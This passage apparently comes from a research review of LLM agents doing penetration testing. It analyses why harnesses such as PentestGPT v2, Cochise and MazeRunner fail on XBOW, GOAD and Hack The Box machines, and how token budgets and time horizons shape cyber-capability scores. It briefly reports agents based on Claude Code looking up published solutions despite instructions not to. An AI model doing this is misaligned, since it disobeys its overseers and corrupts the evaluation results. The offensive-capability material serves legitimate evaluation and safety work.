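Unlike a score, the trace of a failed run can show where an agent's investigation broke down. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted 200 such traces by cause of failure. They concluded that poor planning and memory caused more of the failures than missing tools or knowledge, and that better models alone would not solve the problem.

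The runs came from five harnesses that researchers had built for penetration testing: PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot and Cochise. Deng and colleagues ran each with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and reported the best of three attempts. They used three benchmarks. The first, XBOW, has 104 short web puzzles. The second has 13 practice machines that the agent must take over completely. The third, Game of Active Directory (GOAD), is a practice network of five Windows servers, where the agent must use what it finds on one machine to reach the next.

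### Two kinds of failure

Two researchers read 40 failed traces from each harness, labelled the causes independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Cause of failure | Share of the 200 traces |
|---|---|
| **Tools or knowledge** | **42%** |
| Missing tool or wrong syntax | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| **Planning or memory** | **58%** |
| Forgotten context | 18% |
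| Premature commitment | 16% |
| Poor balance of exploring and exploiting | 12% |
| Broken chains | 12% |

In a failure of tools or knowledge, the agent describes the right approach but carries it out wrongly, for instance with a malformed command. In a failure of planning or memory, the agent doesn't work out how to reach the goal, even though its earlier successes in the run show that it had adequate tools and knowledge.

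Forgotten context means the agent loses something it found earlier, such as a password. Premature commitment means it pursues one path in depth and misses easier ones. A poor balance of exploring and exploiting means it keeps gathering information without acting on it. A broken chain means it completes separate stages of an attack but fails to connect them.

The four planning categories are less reliable than the overall split. The table lists only one cause per trace, but a trace in which the agent forgets a password and so breaks a chain could fit two categories, and the choice between them may be arbitrary.

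### Short and long tasks

The mix of failures depended heavily on task length. On XBOW, where most tasks take one to three steps, 68% of failures came from tools or knowledge. On GOAD, where a successful attack takes five to ten steps, 79% came from planning or memory.

Some of this trend may come from how the researchers classified failures. They attributed a failure to planning only if they had evidence of earlier success, and a longer run has more chances to produce that evidence. The difference between 32% and 79% is large enough that task length probably matters too, but the labels alone can't show how much.

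The overall figure of 58% also depends on how many traces came from each benchmark. Deng and colleagues say they sampled proportionally, but XBOW accounts for 104 of the 122 targets, or 85%. If 85% of the traces had come from XBOW, planning could have caused at most 42% of the failures, even if it caused every failure on the other two benchmarks:

$$0.85 \times 0.32 + 0.15 \times 1 \approx 0.42$$

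An equal split among the benchmarks would fit the published figures better, because planning would then have to cause 63% of failures on the 13 machines, which is between the rates for XBOW and GOAD. A sample with more short puzzles would have given a rate below 58%, so 58% is not a general rate for long cyber tasks.

According to the paper, better engineering can fix failures of tools or knowledge. When the researchers gave PentestGPT better documentation for its tools, its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%, so about 15% of its earlier failures became successes. A much fuller set of tools later raised another agent's score from 54% to 68%, fixing about 30% of its failures. Both shares of failures fixed, 15% and 30%, are well below 68%. Some agents may have got past a tool problem and then failed at something else.

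### Judging how hard a path is

Deng and colleagues trace the planning failures to one missing ability: an agent cannot tell how difficult a path is while it is on it. If it doesn't know whether success is three steps away or thirty, it can't sensibly decide whether to continue. The researchers built a new harness, PentestGPT v2, that gives every path a difficulty score:

$$\text{difficulty} = 0.3\hat{H} + 0.3(1-E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1-S)$$

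Here $\hat{H}$ is the estimated number of remaining steps, scaled so that the shortest current path is 0 and the longest is 1. *E* measures the strength of the evidence so far, *C* is the filled share of the model's context (the text it can take into account at once), and *S* is the success rate on this path.

The agent attacks when the score is below 0.3 and gathers more information when it is above 0.6. Between those values, the model chooses. Suppose an agent has confirmed a weakness (*E* = 0.8) on a path of middling length, has used a fifth of its context and has mostly succeeded so far (*S* = 0.8). The score is 0.29, so it attacks. Suppose its attempts then fail until *S* drops to 0.2, the path becomes the longest and the context is half full. The score rises to 0.62, so the agent goes back to gathering information.

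The harness abandons a path if its score stays above 0.8 after three attempts, though it can return if a new password makes the path more promising. The score depends on how full the agent's context is as well as how difficult the path is. Before context is counted, even a path with the longest estimate, the weakest evidence and no successes scores only 0.71, so the harness can't abandon any path until the context is more than 45% full.

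The model itself estimates how many steps remain. In a pilot study of 50 traces, GPT-4o's estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average, but it ranked longer and shorter paths fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. So even an old model could judge difficulty usefully when asked. The agents in the study may have lacked the habit of asking for that judgment and acting on it, more than the ability to make it.

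### The fall from 58% to 27%

Deng and colleagues report that adding difficulty estimates cut the planning failure rate from 58% to 27% but didn't change the tool failure rate. They give this result in their introduction without stating the number of runs or naming the agents and tasks.

The 58% is the share of the 200 failed traces attributed to poor planning, and the 27% makes sense if it is also a share of those 200. In that case, planning failures fell from 116 to 54, 62 runs became successes, and tool failures stayed at 84. Planning would then account for 39% of the 138 remaining failures. The 27% can't be a share of the remaining failures, because tool failures would then make up the other 73%, but their reported figure stayed at 42%. This interpretation is a reconstruction, and neither percentage is the chance that a new run will fail because of poor planning.

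A separate experiment with GPT-5.2 provides better evidence, because it shows the results as the researchers added each part of the harness in turn.

| Harness | XBOW puzzles | Machines taken over, of 13 | GOAD hosts, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shell with simple prompting | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tools and a reference library | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty estimates and tree search | 77% | 11 | 3 |
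| With external memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Better tools helped most on the short puzzles and not at all on GOAD. This is good evidence that long attacks present a different problem, because it doesn't depend on how anyone labeled the failures. But giving agents memory gained them as many GOAD hosts as giving them difficulty estimates did, which suggests that poor judgment of difficulty was not the only cause of planning failures.

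The third row also combines two changes. The harness estimates difficulty, and it stores possible paths in a tree that it searches systematically. While tuning the system, the researchers removed the penalty that steers the search away from difficult paths. The agent then completed 68.4% of subtasks, compared with 73.8% with the penalty. This difference of about five points is the closest they came to measuring the effect of the difficulty estimate alone, although other parts of the harness still used the estimate.

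PentestGPT v2 compromised the same four GOAD hosts in all three trials, while the older harnesses it was compared with compromised at most two, so reporting the best of three attempts has little effect on this comparison. On XBOW, the new system's best score with Claude Opus 4.5 was 91%, only two points above its average. The results table is labelled as showing averages, but the 91% is a best score.

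More seriously, the researchers tested their own system. They tuned its settings on 30 earlier traces but ran the competing systems with default settings and their original tools. GOAD is also only one network, so repeated success there doesn't show how well the harness would work on others.

### Planning by the harness

PentestGPT v2's memory stores machines, accounts and passwords outside the model's context, much as a human tester keeps notes, but the model still has to choose how to use this information. The difficulty rules leave the model fewer choices, because when difficulty is outside the middle range, a formula determines whether to attack, look further or give up.

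PentestGPT v2's changes of plan are hard to interpret because the same model appears more or less adaptable depending on one number in the harness, the difficulty penalty. On the 13 machines, PentestGPT v2 left a path after an average of 5.1 steps, compared with 12.4 for the original PentestGPT. It also made 2.6 successful changes of path per machine, up from 0.4. These counts come closer to measuring adaptation than a completion rate does. But the backtracking rate rose with the penalty, from 12% with no penalty to 34% at the chosen setting and 51% with the penalty doubled, although the agent completed fewer subtasks at the doubled setting.

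One case study shows the division of labour clearly. The original PentestGPT made 47 failed attempts at one approach and never reconsidered a clue in data it already had. PentestGPT v2 also failed at first, but it looked for alternatives because its difficulty score was rising, and its reference library returned a document that explained the clue. The system changed its plan because of evidence, which is adaptation as defined earlier. But the harness prompted the change and the library supplied the key idea, much as the supervisor and critic did in CTFExplorer.

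The rules can also stop an investigation too early. One machine used a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. PentestGPT v2 identified the service and tried three times to investigate it, then abandoned the path because its difficulty score was too high. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't separate difficult but solvable problems from new ones that need original thinking. On an unfamiliar system, the harness may not be able to distinguish patient investigation from the failure it is designed to prevent.

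*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes CheckMate, a system that gives even more of the planning to software. Each action is listed with the conditions it requires and the effects it has. A planning program works out which actions are possible and chooses one, and the model carries it out. On practice targets, CheckMate's success rate was over 20% higher than Claude Code's, and it cost less than half as much. Wang, Shi and colleagues were also testing their own system. If the gain holds up, it shows that external planning can help a model, but the planning program chose the route, not the model.

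Success in such a harness is therefore good evidence about the model and harness together. To learn how much of the planning a model can do, researchers also need to run it in a harness that stores facts and executes commands but doesn't choose the next step.

### Older harnesses and plain agents

Deng and colleagues argue that much of the earlier work on harnesses only made up for the weaknesses of older models. The five harnesses scored between 27% and 39% on XBOW with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. In relative terms, the best harness scored 44% higher than the worst with GPT-4o, and 22.5% higher with GPT-5.

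In percentage points, the gap shrank less, from 12 to 9. On the 13 machines, the paper reports that the gap narrowed to one machine, with scores of seven or eight under GPT-5, but that range leaves out Cochise, which took over only four. With Cochise included, the gap grew from two machines to four. The gap therefore narrowed on XBOW, but not consistently across the benchmarks.

The experiment with GPT-5.2 supports the argument more strongly. Using a plain shell, the model solved 54% of XBOW, took over eight machines and compromised two GOAD hosts. With the same model, the original PentestGPT and AutoPT did no better on any of the three benchmarks. VulnBot and PentestAgent did slightly better on XBOW and the machines, but no better on GOAD.

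General coding agents do well too. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex on XBOW without any special security software. With GPT-5, Codex solved 70 of the 104 puzzles (67%) in each of two passes, well above the five harnesses' scores with the same model. The gap isn't exact because the two studies used different budgets, and Dhakal and colleagues repaired parts of the benchmark.

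Codex solved 81 puzzles at least once but only 59 both times. A failed trace from one of the other 22 would record a real mistake on a puzzle that Codex was able to solve. Deng and colleagues' 200 traces could include many such failures.

The choice of harness still affected the results. Two other plain coding agents, OpenCode and Pi, solved between 46 and 58 puzzles per pass with the same model. Dhakal and colleagues also conclude that specialised harnesses can measurably raise a score, but found no benefit from adding security instructions to Codex's prompt.

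XBOW's short tasks are a poor test of planning, so GOAD is more relevant to Deng and colleagues' main claim. The best counter-evidence on GOAD comes from a newer version of Cochise. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes a harness of just 630 lines of code, with no formula for difficulty. One part asks the model to maintain a list of tasks and choose the next one, and another carries out the chosen task and returns a summary.

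GOAD has three domains, which are groups of accounts and machines under common administration. The new Cochise compromised all three in three of five runs with Gemini 3 Flash, and in three of five with Claude Opus 4.7. Deng and colleagues had tested an earlier version of Cochise with Gemini 3 Flash and found that it compromised two of five hosts. Counts of domains and hosts aren't directly comparable, but PentestGPT v2 never took the server that controls GOAD's main domain. Cochise, the simpler harness, therefore seems to have gone further in its successful runs than PentestGPT v2 did.

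Gemini 3 Flash appears in both tests, so the improvement must come from the harness, the budget or the way of counting, not from a better model. The result does show that an agent can complete this long attack without a separate difficulty score. The model also does more of the planning in Cochise than in PentestGPT v2, since the harness prompts the model for a plan but leaves the choice to it. That structure may still be important, because an even simpler agent that Happe and Cito tried in pilot runs broke into GOAD but didn't carry the attack through later stages.

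### Agents stuck on one branch

PentestGPT v2 did much worse when another team tested it on new machines. In *MazeRunner*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box, all released between February and April 2026. They barred agents from reading published solutions and allowed each run 20 million tokens.

| System, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Subtasks completed, of 149 | Machines with user access or better | Machines with full control |
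|---|---|---|---|
| MazeRunner | 71 | 6 | 2 |
| PentestGPT v2 | 54 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 51 | 2 | 0 |

PentestGPT v2, with its elaborate planning, completed only three more subtasks than plain Claude Code. Li and colleagues say that its original scores were inflated because it could search the web for unofficial solutions. Their concern is reasonable, since agents based on Claude Code looked up solutions in at least two cases during the new test, despite instructions not to. But the machines and models also differed from those in the original study, so lookup may explain only part of the drop in scores.

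The two teams may not have tested the same software either. Deng and colleagues ran PentestGPT v2 with models from OpenAI and Google, but Happe and Cito describe the released PentestGPT as built on Claude Code and limited to Anthropic's models. Deng and colleagues also tested their system on new machines in a live Hack The Box competition in 2025, where it solved 10 of 13, including all eight rated Easy or Medium. Official solutions were not available during the competition, though unofficial ones may have been.

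Li and colleagues describe a "depth-first trap", in which an agent keeps working on the same branch after an action fails and fills its context with repeated attempts. This pattern closely matches premature commitment. Their harness, MazeRunner, adds a second model that reviews failures and a store of tasks and clues outside the context. On five machines where MazeRunner had done well, removing the reviewer cut the share of subtasks completed from 73.5% to 51.5% and increased token use by more than 80%.

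The team also read the 56 runs that never gained full control of a machine. They found planning errors in 13 of PentestGPT v2's 19 failures, 11 of Claude Code's 20 and 5 of MazeRunner's 17. A failure could have several causes, so these figures aren't comparable with the 58%. MazeRunner's failures more often involved code that didn't work, perhaps because its runs reached the stages where working code was needed.

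This study also compared its authors' own system with competitors, and the advantage depended on the model. With DeepSeek-V3.2, MazeRunner completed 59 subtasks and PentestGPT v2 completed 55, and the whole difference came from one machine. The evidence that agents get stuck is more convincing than the evidence that any one harness is the best way to prevent it.

### Lost facts and outdated facts

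Five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, found similar failures when they reviewed 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* that agents could handle separate stages but often lost track of accounts, passwords and routes when they moved from one stage to the next. The agents also accepted plausible output as proof that an action had worked.

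The review adds that an agent may accurately remember a password or route that no longer works, a problem that Deng and colleagues' categories don't capture well. According to the reviewers, agents that fail to move between machines usually do so because their picture of the network is outdated. A larger memory wouldn't fix this, because the agent would have to treat what it has stored as a guess and check it again, which is a hypothesis test in the sense used here.

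One of the review's main figures, a 31% success rate for complete attacks, comes from *PentestEval* (2025), which also found similar limits in PentestGPT, PentestAgent and VulnBot. Those are three of the five harnesses that Deng and colleagues tested, so the review should not be counted as 111 independent confirmations. The 31% figure also predates the models of 2026.

Some systems in the review did far better. Incalmo, a research harness for networks with several machines, reached its targets in 37 of 40 environments, compared with 3 for the strongest competitor. Li and colleagues note that it relies partly on predefined scripts, so much of that success may be due to the harness rather than the model.

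### Knowing the answer and failing to finish

An audit by the security company ProjectDiscovery points to a different bottleneck. In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar ran Anthropic and open-weight models on 54 web targets without hints and read the failures by hand. There were also 54 failures. In 46 of them, the agent attacked the right weakness but couldn't finish the attack. It failed to find the weakness in only one.

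This may still fit the diagnosis that agents choose their paths badly, because web targets like these are usually short tasks, where Deng and colleagues also found that planning caused a minority of failures. Koyalwar also describes failures of both the kinds that Deng and colleagues identify. One agent worked out the whole attack but made a formatting error, which would count as a tool failure. Another named the correct technique three times in 40 turns and did something else each time, which looks more like a planning failure. A third read the right address and then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong one.

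Koyalwar hasn't separated agents that couldn't carry out an attack from those that could have done so in another run. Two methods of estimating the split disagreed by a factor of about five. The audit is also the work of one researcher at a company with an interest in security testing, although the finding doesn't obviously favour a product.

In the successful runs, most agents recognised a likely weakness and tried it at once, without exploring the whole target first. Koyalwar found that this nearly always worked and took fewer resources than a systematic search. An agent that drops its guess when the test fails is still testing a hypothesis, even if the guess came from pattern recognition. Committing early becomes a planning failure only when the agent keeps pursuing a guess after its test fails.

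The scores in this audit give little indication of which of these things happened. Half of the successful runs left the intended path, and 27% of all successful runs used a different weakness from the one the puzzle's designers intended. Six faulty puzzles exposed the flag without any attack.

### The claim about better models

Deng and colleagues write that "model scaling alone does not eliminate" poor judgment of difficulty. They also say the cause of planning failures is largely independent of the model, but they don't break down the 200 traces by model. Their best evidence is that the four older harnesses in the later comparison never compromised more than two GOAD hosts, even with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and extra reasoning.

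Some of their other results suggest that the model does matter. Two of those harnesses each compromised one GOAD host with GPT-5 and two with GPT-5.2. The PentestGPT v2 harness compromised three hosts with GPT-5.2 and four when the model reasoned for longer.

Forgotten context, the most common planning failure in the study, may be especially likely to become less common as models improve. The study lists limited context among the temporary weaknesses that better models overcome. The same team designed PentestGPT v2's memory around an experiment in which accuracy fell from 94% to 61% as the context went from 40% to 80% full, but the models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all long out of date.

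Counting the causes of failed runs also can't show whether planning failures are disappearing. Suppose an old model fails 80 runs in 100, 46 of them because of planning, and a new model fails 10 in 100, all because of planning. Planning's share of failures rises from 58% to 100%, even though the number of planning failures falls from 46 to 10. To test their claim, Deng and colleagues would need to compare planning failures per attempt across models in the same harness.

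Later results count against the strong form of the claim. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all twelve runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, which suggests that better models can overcome much of the difficulty of a long attack. Deng and colleagues wrote in February that new attacks requiring creative reasoning exceeded the abilities of current models, but Astra did original research on Zero Energy. Astra may still have made many planning mistakes and recovered from them, which the completion count wouldn't show.

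Li and colleagues, who have a stake in external planning, also concede that strong models can sometimes manage without it. They report that Kimi K3, running in its developer's own coding agent, found routes that were not in the machines' standard solutions by continually revising its actions in response to what it observed. They add that such success often takes a large and unpredictable number of tokens and commands.

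## What longer runs and larger budgets show

A larger budget gives an agent more time to investigate a system and revise its plan, but also more chances to find the answer by luck. A score that rises with the budget could reflect either.

### Budgets of 50 million tokens

Until late 2025, testers could limit runs fairly tightly without missing much of what models could do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the research non-profit METR, found that every model did better with more tokens, but most stopped improving far below the token limit.

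AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports a joint study with Irregular of whether this was still true. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of the record, to fit long runs into a model's limited context. They say recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget.

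Larger budgets helped the newer models more than the older ones, and the newer ones were still improving at high budgets. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. According to AISI, many earlier models levelled off because they struggled to keep track of their situation, recover from failures and plan ahead. The newer models may therefore be better at these skills, but the study measured only how often they succeeded. AISI also can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the models rather than the harness.

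Five times as many tokens doesn't necessarily mean five times as much work. An agent usually rereads its record on every turn, and *SWE-Marathon* (2026) found that this rereading accounted for most of the tokens in long software runs. If each turn adds *c* tokens to the record and nothing shortens it, the total after *n* turns is about

$$c(1+2+\dots+n) \approx \frac{cn^2}{2}$$

If reread tokens count towards the budget, five times the budget allows only about 2.2 times as many turns. Compaction slows the growth in total tokens. Token use also depends on the harness. In the same study, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in one harness and 4.8 million in another.

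### The gain from each doubling

AISI found that success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. For a budget *B*, that means

$$\text{success rate} \approx a + b\log_2 B$$

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. Going from 20 million to 40 million tokens adds about as much as going from 10 million to 20 million, although it costs twice as much. The pattern has to end somewhere, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

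As an illustration, AISI says a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, with each doubling adding 5.4 percentage points. At the same rate, reaching 35% would take nearly another 50 million tokens.

Repeated luck can produce the same steady gain per doubling as continued learning. Suppose an agent has ten tasks, and its chances of solving them in a single try are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/1,024. On average it solves 1.0 tasks with one try at each, 1.7 with two, 2.5 with four, 3.4 with eight and 4.4 with sixteen. After the first few tries, each doubling of tries adds nearly one more task, even though the agent learns nothing between them.

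### Cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure that takes account of both price and luck:

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{total cost of all runs}}{\text{number of successful runs}}$$

In one of Irregular's challenges, a leading model had to exploit a mistake in the use of encryption. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs, at an average cost of $3.81 per run, so each success cost about $3.81 / 0.017 = $224. Many attackers could afford that, even though most runs failed.

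The $224 figure is an average, and an attacker who spent that much on independent attempts would still have about a 36% chance of every attempt failing. The figure may also be imprecise. Irregular doesn't say how many runs it made, but a 1.7% success rate would fit one success in about 60 runs. If so, the true average cost of a success could plausibly be anywhere from about $40 to $9,000.

Irregular recommends measuring cost per success mainly when attackers can try many targets, or retry the same one, and failure has few consequences for them. The measure matters less when a failed attempt alerts the defender. If a model never solves a task, cost per success can't be calculated, so Irregular wants testers to report how much they spent before stopping, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 of tokens is very different from one abandoned after $2.

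Cost per success also depends on the token budget at which a tester stops each run. AISI and Irregular expected it to be high at small budgets, where few runs succeed, then to fall, and finally to rise as the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. Their results on difficult tasks followed this pattern.

The curve helps compare one long run with several short ones. If an agent had the same chance of success with every million tokens, whatever it had done before, restarting would lose nothing and cost per success would be the same at every budget. A falling curve means later tokens yield more successes than the average token so far. This could be because the agent has learned something useful, or because the task has early steps that every run must complete before succeeding. A rising curve suggests that restarting would be better than continuing.

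But success rates can also rise with budget because some tasks are harder than others. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models three attempts at each of 39 Cybench tasks, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, then checked which successes had cost $0.80 or less. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 76.1% of attempts within $0.80 and 86.4% within $2.10.

The paper reports costs of $1.03 and $1.45 per solved task, but these totals appear to cover all three attempts at each task, so the cost per successful attempt would be about $0.34 and $0.48. Raising the limit added 12 successes at about $1.54 each, over four times the earlier average of $0.34. This doesn't show that restarting would have been cheaper, because an attempt that has already used $0.80 is more likely to be on a hard task, where a fresh attempt would also be less likely to work.

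### Late success and repeated tries

An agent can solve a task after 10 million tokens without having learned anything earlier in the run. Suppose it always has a 2% chance of success with each million tokens. It would succeed within the first 10 million tokens 18% of the time and between 10 million and 50 million 45% of the time. Late successes would be more common because the later period has four times as many tokens.

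AISI's illustration raises the same problem. One run of 50 million tokens costs as much as 25 runs of 2 million, so the long run's 30% should be compared with the chance that at least one of 25 short runs succeeds. If every task has a 5% chance per run and the runs are independent, that chance is

$$1-0.95^{25} \approx 0.72$$

The 5% is an average, though, and very different sets of tasks can produce it:

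| Chance of success in one short run | Average for one run | Solved at least once in 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% on every task | 5% | 72% |
| One in six on three tasks in ten, none on the rest | 5% | 30% |
| One in two on one task in ten, none on the rest | 5% | At most 10% |

In the first case, the long run does much worse than starting over 25 times. In the middle case, repeated short runs match AISI's 30% closely enough that the long run shows no advantage. In the last, the long run solves tasks that no number of short runs would solve, which would be good evidence that continuing helps. Average success rates therefore can't show whether an agent gains from continuing or only from making more attempts. To find out, testers need to know how the chance of success varies from task to task.

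In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per attempt, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, and was still solving tasks after more than 800 calls. The researchers conclude that in attack tasks, "interaction volume can substitute for per-call quality". GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 percentage points from the higher limit, because it had usually finished before reaching the lower one.

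More spending helped much less on a defensive test that had agents investigate records of past attacks. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had already missed the key evidence. This suggests that persistence is a poor substitute for research when the answer depends on finding a particular fact. But the records are old and public, and GPT-5.5 earned 55% of the points without tools, so the scores partly reflect what the models had memorized.

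### Results for individual tasks

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives results for individual tasks from a joint exercise by government AI institutes, in which AISI led the cyber tests. It reports ten attempts per task by two unnamed open models, called Model E and Model F, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks came from Cybench and from InterCode, a set of 79 introductory puzzles.

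Model F solved 45 of the InterCode puzzles in some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. So on about half the puzzles, the models had an intermediate chance of success, and another attempt could often turn a failure into a success. Both models had almost stopped improving before 1 million tokens, and letting attempts run to 5 million helped very little. A larger budget would therefore have helped these models mainly by allowing more attempts, rather than longer ones.

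Some of the variation came from faults in the tests. The instructions for one puzzle gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

The traces partly explain why longer runs didn't help. Model E used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but its success rate hardly changed when it was given more. In 28.9% of its runs, it made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row, and in 55.3% it wrote consecutive steps of reasoning in nearly the same words. More actions don't give such an agent fresh chances to succeed, because the record of its earlier steps keeps leading it back to the same idea. Model F repeated itself less and tended to give up early.

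Trying a wider variety of actions didn't help either. Testers raised Model E's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 on InterCode. The model made 142% more distinct tool calls, but its average score fell by 39%.

Both models adapted when testers removed one of their tools but left it in the instructions. They usually found a way to do the same work with another tool, which was a simple change of plan based on evidence. Removing the Python tool increased token use on InterCode 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F.

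These models solved only about a tenth of Cybench, so their results may not apply to newer models. Codex with GPT-5 was similarly inconsistent on XBOW. Newer models were far more consistent on AISI's six longest narrow tasks, which take experts more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. A task that needs more work than the limit allows explains this pattern better than a lucky guess does, though the pattern doesn't rule out persistence.

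### One long run against several short ones

Outside cybersecurity, *Infrathon* (2026) compared one long run with the best of two or four short runs at the same total budget. It tested two models on six tasks that involved improving the software AI systems run on. The long run did better in nine of the 12 comparisons. Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude did better with short runs on three. The value of continuing therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

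A long run may do better than several short ones only because the short ones end before the agent can succeed. In the robotics experiments in *SEAR* (2026), one 60-minute session tended to beat three 20-minute sessions when an agent needed more than 20 minutes to succeed for the first time. Kimi K3 submitted a working program for testing in 68% of its two-hour runs but only 10% of its 40-minute runs. The same could happen in a long cyber task, where 25 short runs might all end before they reach the hard part.

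Agents can also become less productive during long runs. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which agents at first improved faster than repeated sampling, then fell behind it as their sessions got longer. In *SWE-Marathon*, one agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Agents in Claude Code passed 41.9% of tasks in runs with little of this repetition, but only 3.2% in runs with the most.

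Some agents also stop before using up their budget, which makes restarting look better than it is. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) found that most of the gain from restarts came from budget the agents would otherwise have left unused. It also cites a study in which the best method was to copy the most promising run at intervals and continue from there. This beat both a single run and a set of independent runs, so keeping earlier progress can help when the harness also drops bad branches.

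On the cyber task Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and the fastest of its twelve runs took 5.3 hours. If the model had the same chance of success in every hour, the fastest run would take at least that long only about 6% of the time. The runs were therefore probably more than a series of independent chances to succeed. The lack of earlier successes could reflect research that built up over several hours, or a sequence of necessary steps that the model completed by trial and error.

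A direct test would stop a set of failed cyber runs at 2 million tokens, then give each task more budget both for an agent that continues with its record and for one that starts again without it. If the agents that continued did better, their earlier work must have helped. A third group could keep the facts it had discovered but lose its record of failed attempts. If it did worse than the agents that kept their full record, remembering the failures had helped, which would be much closer to evidence of adaptation.

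### Time horizons

Budgets also affect the most widely quoted measure of progress, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given chance of success. A researcher estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the model on all the tasks and fits a curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-\ln t)}}$$

Here *t* is the human time, *θ* is the model's ability and *a* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* where $\ln t = \theta$. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of $4^{1/a}$, so horizons at different thresholds can't be compared directly.

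In its May 2026 post on the pace of cyber progress, AISI uses the 80% threshold and its narrow tasks, which test skills such as web security in self-contained systems. It timed human experts on over a third of these tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

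In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At the newer rate, the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, rather than nearly threefold. If any one model is left out, the newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon, so it can't tell how far these models are beyond the old trend.

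Earlier estimates were much lower. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) recalls a June 2025 result in which the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every five months. Peters gave each model one attempt per task, allowed only 15 to 25 tool calls on the puzzles and estimated most of the human times with help from AI. Many of the tasks were public, so memorized solutions could have raised the scores, though the tight limits probably lowered them.

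Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later ran a larger study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes 50% horizons of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Both are more than 30 times Peters' figure, although the models were released less than a year later. A five-month doubling time would raise the horizon only about fivefold in a year, so differences in method probably explain much of the gap.

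The token budget is one such difference. GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when its budget was raised from 2 million tokens to 10 million. At the rate of progress Lyptus estimates, an increase that large would take about ten months. A time horizon therefore describes a model with a particular token budget.

### Task length and strategy

A long horizon shows that a model can do work that takes people a long time, but the reasons it takes them a long time vary. One task may require a series of difficult decisions, while another requires one familiar idea and hours of careful reading. A model that reads quickly could finish the second without much strategy. AISI accepts that human time is an inexact guide to how difficult a task is for a model.

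The way researchers measure human time can distort it further. Peters used Cybench's times for the fastest team on each puzzle, which may reflect several people working on different parts at once. These times don't show how long a typical expert would need alone, or how often the team changed its plan.

A long time horizon also doesn't establish that a model can plan a long attack. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of several hours in Lyptus's study, but Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that it completed none of the CyScenarioBench attacks despite strong results on single tasks. Irregular reports that its performance fell when a task required coordinating work over a long period. Similarly, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks but not on The Last Ones. A time horizon can't show whether such gaps come from weaker planning or ordinary mistakes.

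The length of an agent's own run is an even worse guide. Wang and colleagues distinguish the number of operations a task requires from the number an agent performs, and point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80. The agent that needed 80 may have adapted after every failure or repeated the same mistake 60 times. An agent with a better strategy might have finished in 20 and left less evidence of how it made its choices.

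## Agents beside human experts, novices and real attackers

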